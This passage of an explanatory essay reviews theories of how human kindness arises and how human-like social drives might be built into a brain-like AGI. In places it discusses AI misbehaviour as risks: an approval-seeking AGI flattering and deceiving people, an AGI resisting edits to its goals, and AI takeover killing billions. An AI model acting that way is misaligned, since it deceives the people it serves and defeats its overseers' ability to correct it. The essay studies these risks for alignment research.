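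Byrnes believes Approval Reward makes people at least slightly reluctant to break a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. You know it can't get out, but you don't feel calm, because the predictors respond to the situation's resemblance to others that went badly. He claims this only for the short term, since experience of getting away with things could gradually weaken the reaction.

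It is harder to explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Byrnes first suggested that criticising a liar shows your friends that you value honesty, and they will admire you for it. A reader pointed out that this works only if people already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values. If nobody had ever punished anyone, no one would expect approval for it, and the practice would never start. Sympathy for victims could start the practice where a norm protects someone from harm, but people also punish harmless offences such as wearing the wrong clothes.

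Byrnes accepted that he needed another step. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to register her as an enemy and gets angry with her. No norm is involved yet. But everyone who grows up around such quarrels learns that people get angry at what they dislike. Anger then becomes a way to show what you stand for, so Approval Reward can start to motivate it. The reader found this plausible, provided Byrnes can explain how someone comes to register as an enemy, which he hasn't yet worked out in detail. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes other researchers' view that people have psychological machinery dedicated to learning, following and enforcing norms.

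## Where kindness comes from: rival explanations and the evidence

Byrnes's circuit is one of several explanations for why people care about each other. Some researchers who agree with him that the cortex learns from scratch think kindness needs less inborn machinery than he proposes. Others think evolution supplied far more, or that people mostly learn kindness from their culture. If empathy is a by-product of ordinary learning, an AI might acquire some of it without anyone trying, but if it depends on a large set of evolved mechanisms, rebuilding it in a machine would be a much bigger job.

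### Empathy as a by-product of learning

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy follows from the way brains learn to predict reward and didn't need to evolve separately. No animal can experience the reward for every situation it might meet, so its brain has to learn to predict reward from the patterns active in its world model. The patterns for "I have hurt my hand" and "she has hurt her hand" overlap, because a world model that kept separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would need at least twice the space and twice the data. A predictor that has learned only from one's own injuries will therefore also respond to another person's.

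This would also explain mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same. Millidge thinks they simply represent the action regardless of who performs it, much as we recognise an object wherever it appears.

Here is a minimal version with invented numbers. Suppose the predictor uses two features of the world model. One, p, is 1 when the concept of pain is active. The other, b, is 1 when signals of injury arrive from one's own body. The prediction is

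reward = w₁p + w₂b

and both weights start at zero. When a child hurts herself, p and b are both 1 and the reward is −1. The two features always occur together, so learning splits the credit between them and both weights settle at −0.5. Then she sees someone else get hurt, which makes p = 1 and b = 0. The predictor gives −0.5, half of what it gives for her own injuries, although nothing bad has happened to her.

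Byrnes raised a problem with this in the comments on Millidge's post. Each time the predictor responds to someone else's experience, the predicted reward doesn't arrive, and the resulting error should train it to tell the two cases apart. In the example, the weights would move to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1. These still predict the child's own pain perfectly but give zero for anyone else's. Yet many adults wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach, so something must stop the correction. A pause in learning like the one Byrnes proposes would leave the weights at −0.5.

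Millidge answered that the correction often does happen, since people grow used to suffering they see a lot of. Where empathy survives, he suggested, the brain may pass the mistaken prediction to another region, which determines whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then produces real reward or punishment. This concedes a good deal to Byrnes, because that region would do much the same job as his compassion/spite circuit. Byrnes asked in reply how the region tells friends from enemies, a question he was working on himself.

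A comment titled *I expected quite different argument for empathy* suggests, as a compromise, that learned reward models provide only the potential for empathy. This seems right, because generalisation explains why the brain would have a rough signal about other people's feelings, but not why the signal lasts or why it makes anyone want to help.

Generalisation might also produce the wrong motive. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that an agent that models your love of chocolate may come to like chocolate more itself, without caring whether you get any. If there is only one bar, the agent would then compete with you for it.

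Millidge separates empathy from the ability to work out what others are thinking. He expects any capable world model to learn that ability, because simulating people is a very good way to predict them. He expects empathy only in agents that have to learn a reward model. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly and already knows the value of every outcome, would understand a person's distress in detail but feel nothing about it. Millidge doesn't claim that empathy would be enough for safety, but he hopes it would give developers a weak signal they could measure and strengthen.

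### Values that grow from experience

Shard theory requires the genome to specify even less at the start. In *Shard Theory*, a series of posts, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) try to explain how people come to have values. They argue in one post that the genome can't specify values directly in the brain, which is close to the problem of unlabelled patterns that led Byrnes to his circuit. Pope and Turner conclude that people are born with fairly simple rewards and build the rest through learning.

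A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone who sees her friend smile. Her reward system responds, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Similar situations then bring similar thoughts to mind. After many such episodes, she has something like a friendship shard, which competes with other shards whenever she makes a decision. On this view, a man can be patient with his children and vicious to other drivers because different shards are active at home and on the road.

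The example begins with a rewarding smile, though, and learning can't explain why the first smile was rewarding. Byrnes's circuit would explain that, so the two accounts mostly fit together. They disagree about how elaborate the inborn part has to be. If Pope and Turner are right, a developer could use a fairly crude social reward and concentrate on giving the AI the right experiences. On Byrnes's account, a crude reward would probably produce a ruthless agent however carefully the developer chose those experiences.

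### Inborn modules and learned norms

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby take their best-known evidence for inborn modules from a logic puzzle. People choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule with the same logical form lets people take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, and the task is to catch cheats. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats. But adults have had decades of practice with social rules, so the puzzle can't distinguish an inborn mechanism from a well-learned skill.

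Others think kindness comes mostly from culture. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People in societies with more market trade and more cooperation in their work tended to offer more.

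Such a range is hard to explain if biology fixes how generous people are, but the game measures what people consider a proper offer and what they expect the other player to refuse, which is only loosely related to whether they care about that player. Byrnes's account also allows for cultural differences, since Approval Reward leads people to adopt the norms of those they admire. A machine without that drive could learn human norms as facts about humans without adopting them.

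The table lists what each explanation leads us to expect.

| Explanation | Where concern for others comes from | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated circuit (Byrnes) | Innate wiring that turns another's apparent feeling into reward | Specific cells, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that affect social drives and leave hunger alone |
| Generalisation (Millidge) | A reward predictor that responds to others as if to oneself | Some empathy in nearly all mammals, and more of it towards similar individuals |
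| Shard theory (Pope and Turner) | Simple rewards and a lifetime of experience | Concern that depends on an individual's own history and on context |
| Evolved modules | Many inborn, specialised mechanisms | Elaborate social behaviour without any chance to learn it |
| Cultural learning | Norms learned from other people | Large differences between societies, and little kindness in animals without culture |

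### Rats that open doors

Rats sometimes help each other, though they have no human culture or moral philosophy. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), housed rats in pairs for two weeks. Then, for an hour a day over 12 days, they shut one rat of each pair in a narrow tube inside an arena and left the other free. Only the free rat could open the tube's door, and nobody had taught it how. Of 30 rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 learned to open the door and kept doing it, compared with 5 of 40 in the control conditions, which included an empty tube and a tube with a toy rat inside.

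The researchers also gave some rats a second tube containing five chocolate chips. The rats opened both tubes about equally quickly and left an average of one and a half chips for the cagemate, although they could have eaten all five first.

The rat may instead open the door because it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening the door. But these rats had already learned to open it when that brought them a companion. Silberberg and colleagues, in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014), used the separate compartment from the beginning, and their rats didn't learn to open the door. The wish for company therefore seems to be at least part of the explanation.

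The more informative experiment for our purposes tested which rats a rat will help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. The researchers then had mothers of another strain raise some pups from birth, so the pups never met rats of their own strain. As adults, these rats helped strangers of the strain that had raised them but not strangers of their own biological strain.

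This counts against the idea that rats are born with a template of their own strain and help whatever matches it. It also counts against the simplest version of Millidge's theory, because a fostered rat still has the body and smell of its biological strain, so a predictor that generalised from the rat itself should favour that strain. The results fit shard theory and Byrnes's account, in which experience determines who counts as a friend. But they do little to favour one account over the other, since the experiment tested whom a rat helps, not what makes helping rewarding.

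Another drug experiment by the same laboratory is relevant to the size of the reward. In *Anxiolytic treatment impairs helping behavior in rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The rats stopped opening the door for a trapped cagemate but still opened it for chocolate. Byrnes's formula gives this result if the drug lowers arousal. Millidge can explain it too. On his account, the free rat helps because it feels some of the trapped rat's distress, which a calming drug would dull.

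Millidge cites other experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive shocks, and refused to pull a lever for food if it would shock another rat. These results match his prediction that empathy should be common among mammals. One of his readers replied that the two results need different explanations. Flinching does a rat almost no harm, so it might persist as an error, but giving up food is a serious loss. The reader would expect learning to remove an error that harmful, unless evolution had added a specific push towards empathy.

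The brain may also respond to everyone's distress at first and become selective afterwards. Millidge describes a study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents that used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Their brains initially responded to suffering in both groups, but the response to the other side then fell while the response to their own side grew. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found something comparable in *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* (2021). Parts of the cortex were active whichever strain the trapped rat belonged to, but the striatum, which is central to reward, was active only for the familiar strain.

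Millidge argues that the cortex must learn to suppress the response to outsiders, because evolution couldn't know in advance who they would be. But a learned judgment about who is an outsider could equally feed into an inborn switch, as Byrnes proposes. Recordings of this kind show the order of events but can't show which parts an animal was born with.

### Cells for comfort and company

Experiments that switch cells on and off are better at testing for dedicated circuits. Wu and colleagues, in *Neural control of affiliative touch in prosocial interaction* (2021), studied mice that groom a stressed partner. They traced this comforting behaviour to a group of cells in the medial amygdala that connects to the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. Activating these cells made mice groom their partners more, and silencing them made mice groom less.

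In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice also respond to an unconscious partner. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Wenjian Sun and colleagues put a mouse in a cage with an anaesthetised companion. The mouse sniffed and groomed it, and then often bit its mouth and pulled its tongue out. This opened the companion's airway and helped it recover sooner. Mice also removed objects that the researchers had placed in the companion's mouth. They did more for familiar partners than for strangers, and the behaviour depended partly on hypothalamic cells that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in parental care and social bonding. In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Fangmiao Sun, Wu and Hong linked such behaviour to the medial amygdala and found that its cells respond differently to an unconscious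 partner than to a stressed one.

Pulling an unconscious companion's tongue is unusual behaviour, and laboratory mice have had no chance to learn that it works. It therefore looks inborn, which favours modules or dedicated circuits over explanations based only on general learning. The behaviour is weaker evidence about motive, because a mouse could have a reflex to clear a companion's mouth without finding the companion's recovery rewarding, just as a bird can sit on its eggs without wanting chicks.

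The hypothalamus also seems to contain a drive for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu and colleagues found two groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus of mice. One group becomes active when a mouse is alone, and the other when it rejoins its companions. The two groups have opposing effects, much as hunger and fullness do. Seeing or smelling other mice didn't satisfy the drive without touch.

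These studies support the claim that deep brain structures contain specific social machinery. They also point towards the region where Byrnes guessed the social attention reflex would be, and touch is one of the cues on his list. This is encouraging but not very specific, because the preoptic area is also involved in parenting, mating, sleep and body temperature. His proposal centres on cells that receive an estimate of what another animal feels and turn it into reward, and none of these experiments has found such cells. Wanting company is also different from caring about one's companions, since a lonely mouse would be satisfied by a warm neighbour in any mood.

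### Learning for others, and children who don't seem to care

People can learn from rewards that go to someone else. Lockwood and colleagues, in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), scanned people's brains while they chose between symbols that paid out with different probabilities. In some rounds the money went to the person choosing, in others to a stranger, and in others to nobody. People learned which symbols paid a stranger, but more slowly than which symbols paid themselves. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire learned faster for the stranger.

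The researchers fitted a model with the same kind of error signal, δ, described earlier. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked the error only when the money was for the other person. If the predictor for one's own rewards merely generalized to other people's, as in Millidge's theory, we might not expect a region that responds specifically to rewards for others. But a brain scan averages over many neurons, so it reveals little about how they are wired. The participants may also have wanted to look generous or to follow the instructions, and neither motive requires concern for the stranger.

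Twin studies approach the question through people who show little concern. Psychologists describe children as having callous-unemotional traits when they feel little guilt and seem indifferent to other people's feelings. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people, so researchers can estimate how much genes contribute to differences between children. The simplest formula is

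heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. If these were 0.7 and 0.4, heritability would be 0.6. The home that twins share would account for 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 would come from experiences the twins don't share and from errors of measurement.

Viding and colleagues, in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), applied a related method to teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins. Genes accounted for 67 percent of the difference between children with extreme callous-unemotional traits and other children, and the shared home had no detectable effect. The heritability of antisocial behaviour was 81 percent for antisocial children with these traits and 30 percent for those without them.

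This counts against the idea that callous homes mostly explain callous children. But it doesn't show that kindness is innate, because heritability is about differences between people in a particular population. Nearly every child in the study grew up among people who taught sharing and punished cruelty. If that teaching is essential to kindness, its importance wouldn't show up in a study where nearly every child received it.

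The result doesn't identify a mechanism either. The genes might affect a dedicated social circuit, general arousal or how well a child learns from punishment. Millidge favours the last kind of explanation. He says psychopaths have problems well beyond empathy, including blunted emotions, reckless risk-taking and difficulty learning from punishment, and he attributes these to a poor reward model. Byrnes's explanation, unusually low arousal, also predicts some problems outside social life. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to find people who learn normally from punishment and react normally to danger but still don't care about others.

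On balance, the animal experiments suggest that the brain's social machinery is inborn, but that animals need experience to learn which individuals matter. This broadly fits Byrnes's account, but it would also fit many other possible circuits.

### Whether AI training would repeat the accident

Even if researchers knew how people come to be kind, they would still have to decide what this implies for a machine with a different history and design. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it implies very little. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues against the hope that an AI that grows up among other agents, and is rewarded for treating them well, will end up caring about them as people do.

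People who have this hope point out that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. Most of us are fairly good at spotting someone who only pretends to care, so people who really care have an advantage. Soares replies that evolution selected for winning allies and trust, and that caring is only one way to win them. An agent could instead build a record of honesty, let others inspect its thinking, or merge with its allies.

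Agents that adopt some of their partners' goals can still differ in how much weight they give those goals, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they notice. Human evolution settled these details in one way, and Soares expects that a very different mind would have different ones and would not be nice in any sense we would recognise. We know from experience that power corrupts people, but an AI might have an equivalent weakness with a different trigger, which nobody would think to guard against.

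Soares also finds it plausible that people model other minds with the same machinery they use to model their own, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. This is very close to Millidge's mechanism, but Soares draws the opposite lesson. In his view, an AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, with several separate parts serving the functions that pain serves in us, and then there would be no shared format to generalise across. Millidge accepts that a mind distributed across a data centre would be very unlike ours, but he thinks training on human text could bring its concepts closer to our experience.

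Soares's last argument is that an AI might discard its niceness once it starts to examine itself. He imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. On noticing the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to distant people or discard it as a quirk. He compares this to someone who loves sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. The pleasure is much stronger than the doubt, but after enough reflection the person may side with the doubt.

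#### People as evidence about how values form

Turner and Pope think alignment researchers have neglected their best source of data, which is humans. One post in their series is titled "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", and Pope defended studying how people develop values on the podcast AXRP (2023). They compare AI training with learning in a single human lifetime, and another post in the series calls evolution a bad analogy for AGI.

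If this is the right comparison, much of Soares's argument is about the wrong process. Evolution produced human kindness once, under conditions nobody will repeat. But each child who grows up to care about others is a new example of a learning system forming that value, and researchers can study how it happens. People who favour this approach also say that the appeal to special evolutionary conditions would rule out aeroplanes, which engineers built without reproducing the particular pressures under which birds evolved to fly.

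This evidence is limited because nearly all the examples share the same inborn rewards. We can learn a lot from billions of childhoods about the effects of different experiences, but very little about the effects of a different reward function. Callous children may be the closest thing to a natural experiment on the latter, and the twin study suggests that a good home helps them less than we might hope.

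#### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano addressed a related claim in a 2023 comment on a later post by Soares. He disputes that AI would almost certainly care so little about people that it would kill them all for trivial gains, though he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. By kindness he means only giving some weight to what weak creatures want, and he thinks people would use much more than a millionth of their resources for this. An AI willing to use only a trillionth of its resources on us might still let us live, since it would have the resources of much of the universe.

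Christiano begins with the only intelligent species we have observed, which turned out to be slightly kind. Someone might object that we are impressed by kindness only because we happen to have it. He answers that any species about to build powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will be kind to them, so we aren't asking about kindness just because of our own quirks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, has listed about ten features of human history that made us kind, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to understand each other. Christiano also thinks this list counts against Soares's side, because if there are so many separate ways to become kind, other minds will probably have a few of their own. If ten independent factors each added an average of 1 unit of kindness, with a standard deviation of 1, the total would have an average of 10 and a standard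 deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Very unkind minds would then be rare.

This argument works if each factor adds some kindness on its own. But if kindness needs all ten, and a new kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of getting each one, it has a 0.5¹⁰ chance of getting them all, or about one in a thousand. Byrnes's formula multiplies its factors, so the reward disappears if any one is missing. His account therefore gives Soares some support, at least for agents that can get kindness only from an innate reward and not from human text.

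Christiano points out that AI training has its own sources of kindness, since developers train models to imitate people who are mostly kind and reward the models for treating people well. He thinks a fairly low estimate of the chance that AI will be kind is defensible, but an estimate of roughly zero is not. He finds one opposing argument persuasive, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever and has had little time to remove kindness since, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that an AI will stop being kind if developers train it long enough in situations where kindness is a serious handicap. This resembles the concern about language models and heavy RL.

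Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them would go badly for us. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived, or give them power long before they had the wisdom to use it. Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound much harder than it is, since someone who wants to help will usually change a plan that the other party hates. The exchange moved Soares a little, and he said he had become more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and alter them to suit its own preferences. He put the probability of this at one in a thousand or higher.

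#### Choosing the reward on purpose

Both men are mostly discussing kindness that nobody deliberately built. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a different situation, in which the source code of a brain-like AGI has a slot for the reward function and programmers can put whatever they want in it. If they know which reward they need, they don't have to hope that competition among AIs will produce it. In the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*, Byrnes strongly agreed with Soares that a blind, evolution-like search for nice AIs would be a bad idea. He wants to understand human drives partly so that researchers can eventually predict what an AGI with given drives and training will come to want.

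A reviewer of the shard theory posts made the same point about the details of human history. What our ancestors went through affects our kindness only through the brains we ended up with, so someone who understood those brains could ignore the food shortages and tribal politics that shaped them.

This largely answers Soares's argument that selection could have favoured something other than caring. It answers his argument about settings only if researchers find the right ones, and Byrnes still can't specify in detail what makes someone register as an enemy. The objection about architecture is somewhat weaker, because brain-like AGI would by definition share the brain's learning and decision algorithms, though its body and upbringing could still differ greatly from ours.

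Almost all of the argument about reflection still holds, and Byrnes said he strongly agreed that things can go wrong during reflection. The reviewer was more hopeful, because an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid changes that would remove that value. But an agent may value altruism for a while before it endorses that value, and the reviewer agreed that getting it safely through that period would probably be difficult.

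## How human social drives could be put into an AI

Byrnes's main reason for hope is that at least a few people turn out wise and kind. Their brains learn from reward, so some combination of reward function and upbringing can produce such a person, and something similar might work in a brain-like AGI. He also argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably are too, and that if people aren't, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds.

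### What the existence argument proves

This argument is a good reply to the claim that an agent trained by reward has to be ruthless. It gives much less guidance on what to build, because cruel people have human reward functions too. Any good future that people bring about will also be the work of many people who argue with and restrain each other, so the argument doesn't show that a single kind person with vastly more power than anyone has had would bring one about alone.

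In *Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), the twelfth post of his introductory series, Byrnes describes an easy way and a hard way to argue that an AGI with human social drives would be safe. The easy way is to look at how people behave, which works only if the AGI is within the human range in every respect. He is sure it won't be. It is unlikely to grow up in a human body among humans. Neuroscientists probably won't recover all of the social circuitry, and he suggests they can realistically hope to understand the 20 percent that accounts for 80 percent of social behaviour. Developers might also give the AGI ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a human head. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. He considers the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley both very clever, but as far as he can tell only Noether was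 a good person.

The hard way is to learn exactly how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and then predict what a different combination would produce. Byrnes says this needs a textbook that nobody has written. The existence argument gives us some reason to think such a textbook is possible, but it doesn't provide any of the content.

### Raising an AGI

People often suggest solving this problem by raising the AGI in a loving family. Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that it often ended in serious injury. He quotes an old essay by Yudkowsky, who argued that children respond to kind parents because they have inborn machinery for doing so, and that an AI that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips after a happy childhood.

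A 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues has a more careful version, in which developers first install social drives copied from people and then give the AGI a family. Byrnes thinks this upbringing would probably work, but he worries about how long it would take. If an AGI learned a thousand times faster than a person, it would get through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of conversation with a human at normal speed, those conversations would take 208 days, nearly thirty times as long as everything else. A competitor who skipped the conversations would be far ahead. Several copies of the AGI could shorten the process by talking to different people at once and pooling what they learned. Byrnes prefers to rely mostly on videos, since developers can speed those up. He notes that in most cultures children learn largely by watching, with little deliberate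 teaching.

He also expects the effects of childhood to fade. Children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits, and an AGI that keeps learning would similarly settle into whatever behavior suits its reward function and environment. But before that happened, it might do something irreversible or edit its own code, so he would still choose its childhood carefully.

### Two plans

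Byrnes has had two general plans in mind since at least 2022. In the first, which he calls controlled AGI, programmers decide what the AGI should want and install that desire. In the second, social-instinct AGI, they install drives modelled on human ones and let the AGI's desires develop from them. Programmers would base their confidence in a controlled AGI on knowing what it wants, but they would have to base their confidence in a social-instinct AGI on understanding the process that produced its wants.

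His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) is a version of controlled AGI, and it starts with the moon. Suppose the person you admire most in the world tells you that the moon is the best thing there is, and you are so impressed that you become a moon enthusiast. You collect moon trading cards, you volunteer when NASA wants astronauts, and you would do a lot to stop a supervillain from blowing it up. Your brain now assigns a high value to the concept of the moon, and this affects every thought that has the moon in it. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

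V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here each v is the value of one concept, and each w is that concept's share of the thought.

Programmers would do the same thing to an AGI deliberately. They would find the concept "human flourishing" in its world model, give it a very high value, perhaps 100, and set everything else to zero. If flourishing makes up half of the thought of curing a disease, that thought scores 50. The thought of recharging its battery scores zero, unless the AGI thinks of recharging as a step towards human flourishing. No real agent can work out every connection each time, so Byrnes would let useful steps slowly acquire some value of their own. He concedes that the AGI might later reflect on what it cares about and choose those steps over human flourishing.

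The programmers also have to find the right concept. They could show the AGI videos and note which artificial neurons become active when someone says "human flourishing", but those neurons might represent only a person in a video saying the words. Byrnes would investigate the neurons further before using them. He didn't choose "being helpful" as the goal, partly because programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful to find the right neurons, and they couldn't tell from the outside whether it was pretending. The timing is also delicate, because the AGI must understand the concept before it becomes able and willing to resist the edit.

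In the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment*, a reader doubted that a desire installed in an AGI would stay attached to the real thing. Byrnes had argued that someone who loves the moon wouldn't trick herself into believing that a paper circle on her ceiling was the moon, because she would judge that plan by her present love of the actual moon. The reader replied that people do this sort of thing all the time. For example, some people who value peace and harmony avoid every argument, which leaves their conflicts unresolved. The reader also argued that an agent that can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one can only care about the shape of people's lips. Byrnes agreed that something like the peace-and-harmony case could happen to his AGI even if programmers followed all his instructions.

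By the end of 2025, he had a main worry about each plan, which he explained in *My AGI safety research*. He worries that controlled AGI fits badly with a system that never stops learning, because new knowledge and technology can make it unclear what the concept installed by the programmers covers. For example, it is unclear whether "human flourishing" covers people who have radically altered their bodies and minds. The AGI's motives would also be unlike those of any agent that has existed, so no existing agent shows that this plan can work. With social-instinct AGI, he worries that human drives have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. He calls both plans a "hacky mess".

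He now also sees the plans as two points on a spectrum, from letting reward reshape an AGI's desires indefinitely to stopping that process early. An AGI whose desires keep changing to fit the reward will learn to exploit mistakes in the reward function. If the changes stop, its desires stay attached to old concepts while its understanding of the world continues to develop. "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks," he wrote. But developers could combine the plans, for instance by installing social drives as a safeguard in case a chosen goal has unexpected results.

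### Three ingredients

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that someone has built a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI and asks him what to put in its reward function. He tentatively suggests starting with a modified version of human social drives, and lists three ingredients for getting them into a machine.

#### Concepts of emotion with labels

The AGI first needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that its reward function can use. Byrnes considers three ways to get them.

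Developers could imitate the brain by giving the AGI human-like emotions of its own and having a predictor learn to recognise them from innate signals, as Byrnes thinks a child's brain does. Someone would have to write those emotions into the code, but nobody has a complete working model of human emotions and moods. Byrnes thinks one might come from a full wiring diagram of a human brain, plus an enormous amount of work to interpret it.

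Programmers could use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, to find and label an AGI's concepts of human emotions. An AGI that watched a lot of people would form these concepts simply to predict what they do next. Byrnes leans towards this option. But if programmers keep updating the labels, the AGI may eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the labels may lose their meaning as the AGI's concepts change.

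Programmers could also write the concepts by hand. Byrnes suspects that this doesn't even make sense, because although they could easily list emotions, the AGI would still have to learn how sadness connects to a certain tone of voice, a cancelled wedding or an unusually tidy kitchen.

#### Thinking about people with those concepts

An AGI could understand sadness and still never think about it when dealing with a sad person. Byrnes would therefore build in something like the social attention reflex. Detectors for faces and voices would make the AGI attend to a person and consider what that person feels, and the AGI would get some reward just for paying attention to people. Existing machine learning is probably good enough to build these detectors.

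Byrnes can't think of any other plausible way to do this. It is hard to decide what should trigger the detectors, which help determine whom the AGI cares about. The detectors in people also seem to respond to charming animals. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI's detectors to people alone and trust that people will want it to treat animals well, as they mostly do when it requires no sacrifice. The AGI also has to learn that the people around it are real and that characters in videos are not. In his 2023 plan, Byrnes thought this might require some training in a robot body.

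#### Turning the concepts into reward

The last component is a circuit that turns someone's apparent feelings into reward. Videos can supply Sympathy Reward, because the AGI can respond to a character's joy or pain. But nobody in a video is thinking about the AGI, so Approval Reward requires live conversation, in which someone asks the AGI to solve a problem and says "great!" when it does.

Developers could use a classifier to choose whom the AGI admires, an advantage over parents, who can't stop their teenagers from idolizing terrible people. But an AGI that wants real people's approval may flatter and deceive them to get it. Byrnes would accept some of this risk because wanting approval also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness. He expects to need a messy balance between motives and doesn't know what the right balance is.

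### Leaving out spite

Byrnes sees no reason to give an AGI the rewards people get from an enemy's suffering or fury. In the simplified formula from earlier, reward = s × a × v, programmers could keep s positive, so that nobody ever registers as an enemy. He thinks compassion and spite come from separable circuits, which would let developers turn spite down to zero and turn compassion up beyond the human range. (Sympathy and approval are much harder to separate, because he thinks a single circuit produces both.)

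An AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, he says, out of sympathy for their victims. Under the formula, though, this may depend on how many people enjoy the bullying. Suppose arousal is the same for everyone, the victim's feeling is −0.8 and the bully's is +0.3. The total is −0.5, so the AGI has a reason to step in. If four onlookers enjoy the scene as much as the bully, the total is 5 × 0.3 − 0.8 = +0.7, and the AGI is better off letting it continue. A person who saw the bully and his friends as enemies wouldn't have this problem. An AGI without enemies would need some other reason to discount cruel pleasures, perhaps pride in being fair.

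Byrnes's own concern is that an AGI built without spite might misread spiteful people. If the AGI works like a brain, it learns to recognise an emotion in others by first feeling that emotion itself, so without spite it would have no innate signal with which to label the concept. He suggests that developers might have to include spite at a very low level or only during training, or that they could leave it out and use interpretability to find the missing concept. A reader of his July 2026 post predicted that whatever makes an AGI capable of friendship would tend to make it capable of enmity too, and doubted that developers could separate the two at all.

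### Why sympathy needs approval

If sympathy were an AGI's only social drive, it would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Most people also want to run their own lives, but the AGI would care about their wishes only when those wishes affected how people felt. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might even replace us with matter arranged to feel nothing but bliss. He grants that worse futures are possible, but hardly anyone would choose this one.

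Approval Reward is meant to prevent this by giving the AGI a self-image to live up to, like the one that stops most people from drugging an unhappy friend. Byrnes thinks this is the only way to get honesty and helpfulness that aren't just means to an end.

The two drives must also be in proportion. Byrnes argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so a range in between should do some good without taking over. He knows this argument isn't conclusive. An example with invented numbers shows what could go wrong. Let k be the strength of sympathy. Ordinary help raises people's happiness by 10 and takes the AGI 1 unit of effort, so it scores 10k − 1. Forcing drugs on people raises their happiness by 100 but lowers the AGI's pride by 50, so it scores 100k − 50. The AGI will help people, and won't drug them, if k is between 0.1 and about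 0.54.

Now suppose the AGI invents a drug that raises happiness by 1,000. Forcing it on people beats ordinary help once k exceeds 0.05. At that value, k is still too low for the AGI to help anyone in the ordinary way, so no value of k works any more. A safe range exists only if the AGI's distaste for drugging people grows along with its power to do it.

### Two routes to pride

The outcome therefore depends on what the AGI takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways people come to be proud of something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur.

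The person-first route starts with Bob's friends and favourite celebrities, who love wine. They are pleased with him when he talks about it, and he enjoys that. He soon feels good about his knowledge of wine even when he is alone, because he can imagine their approval.

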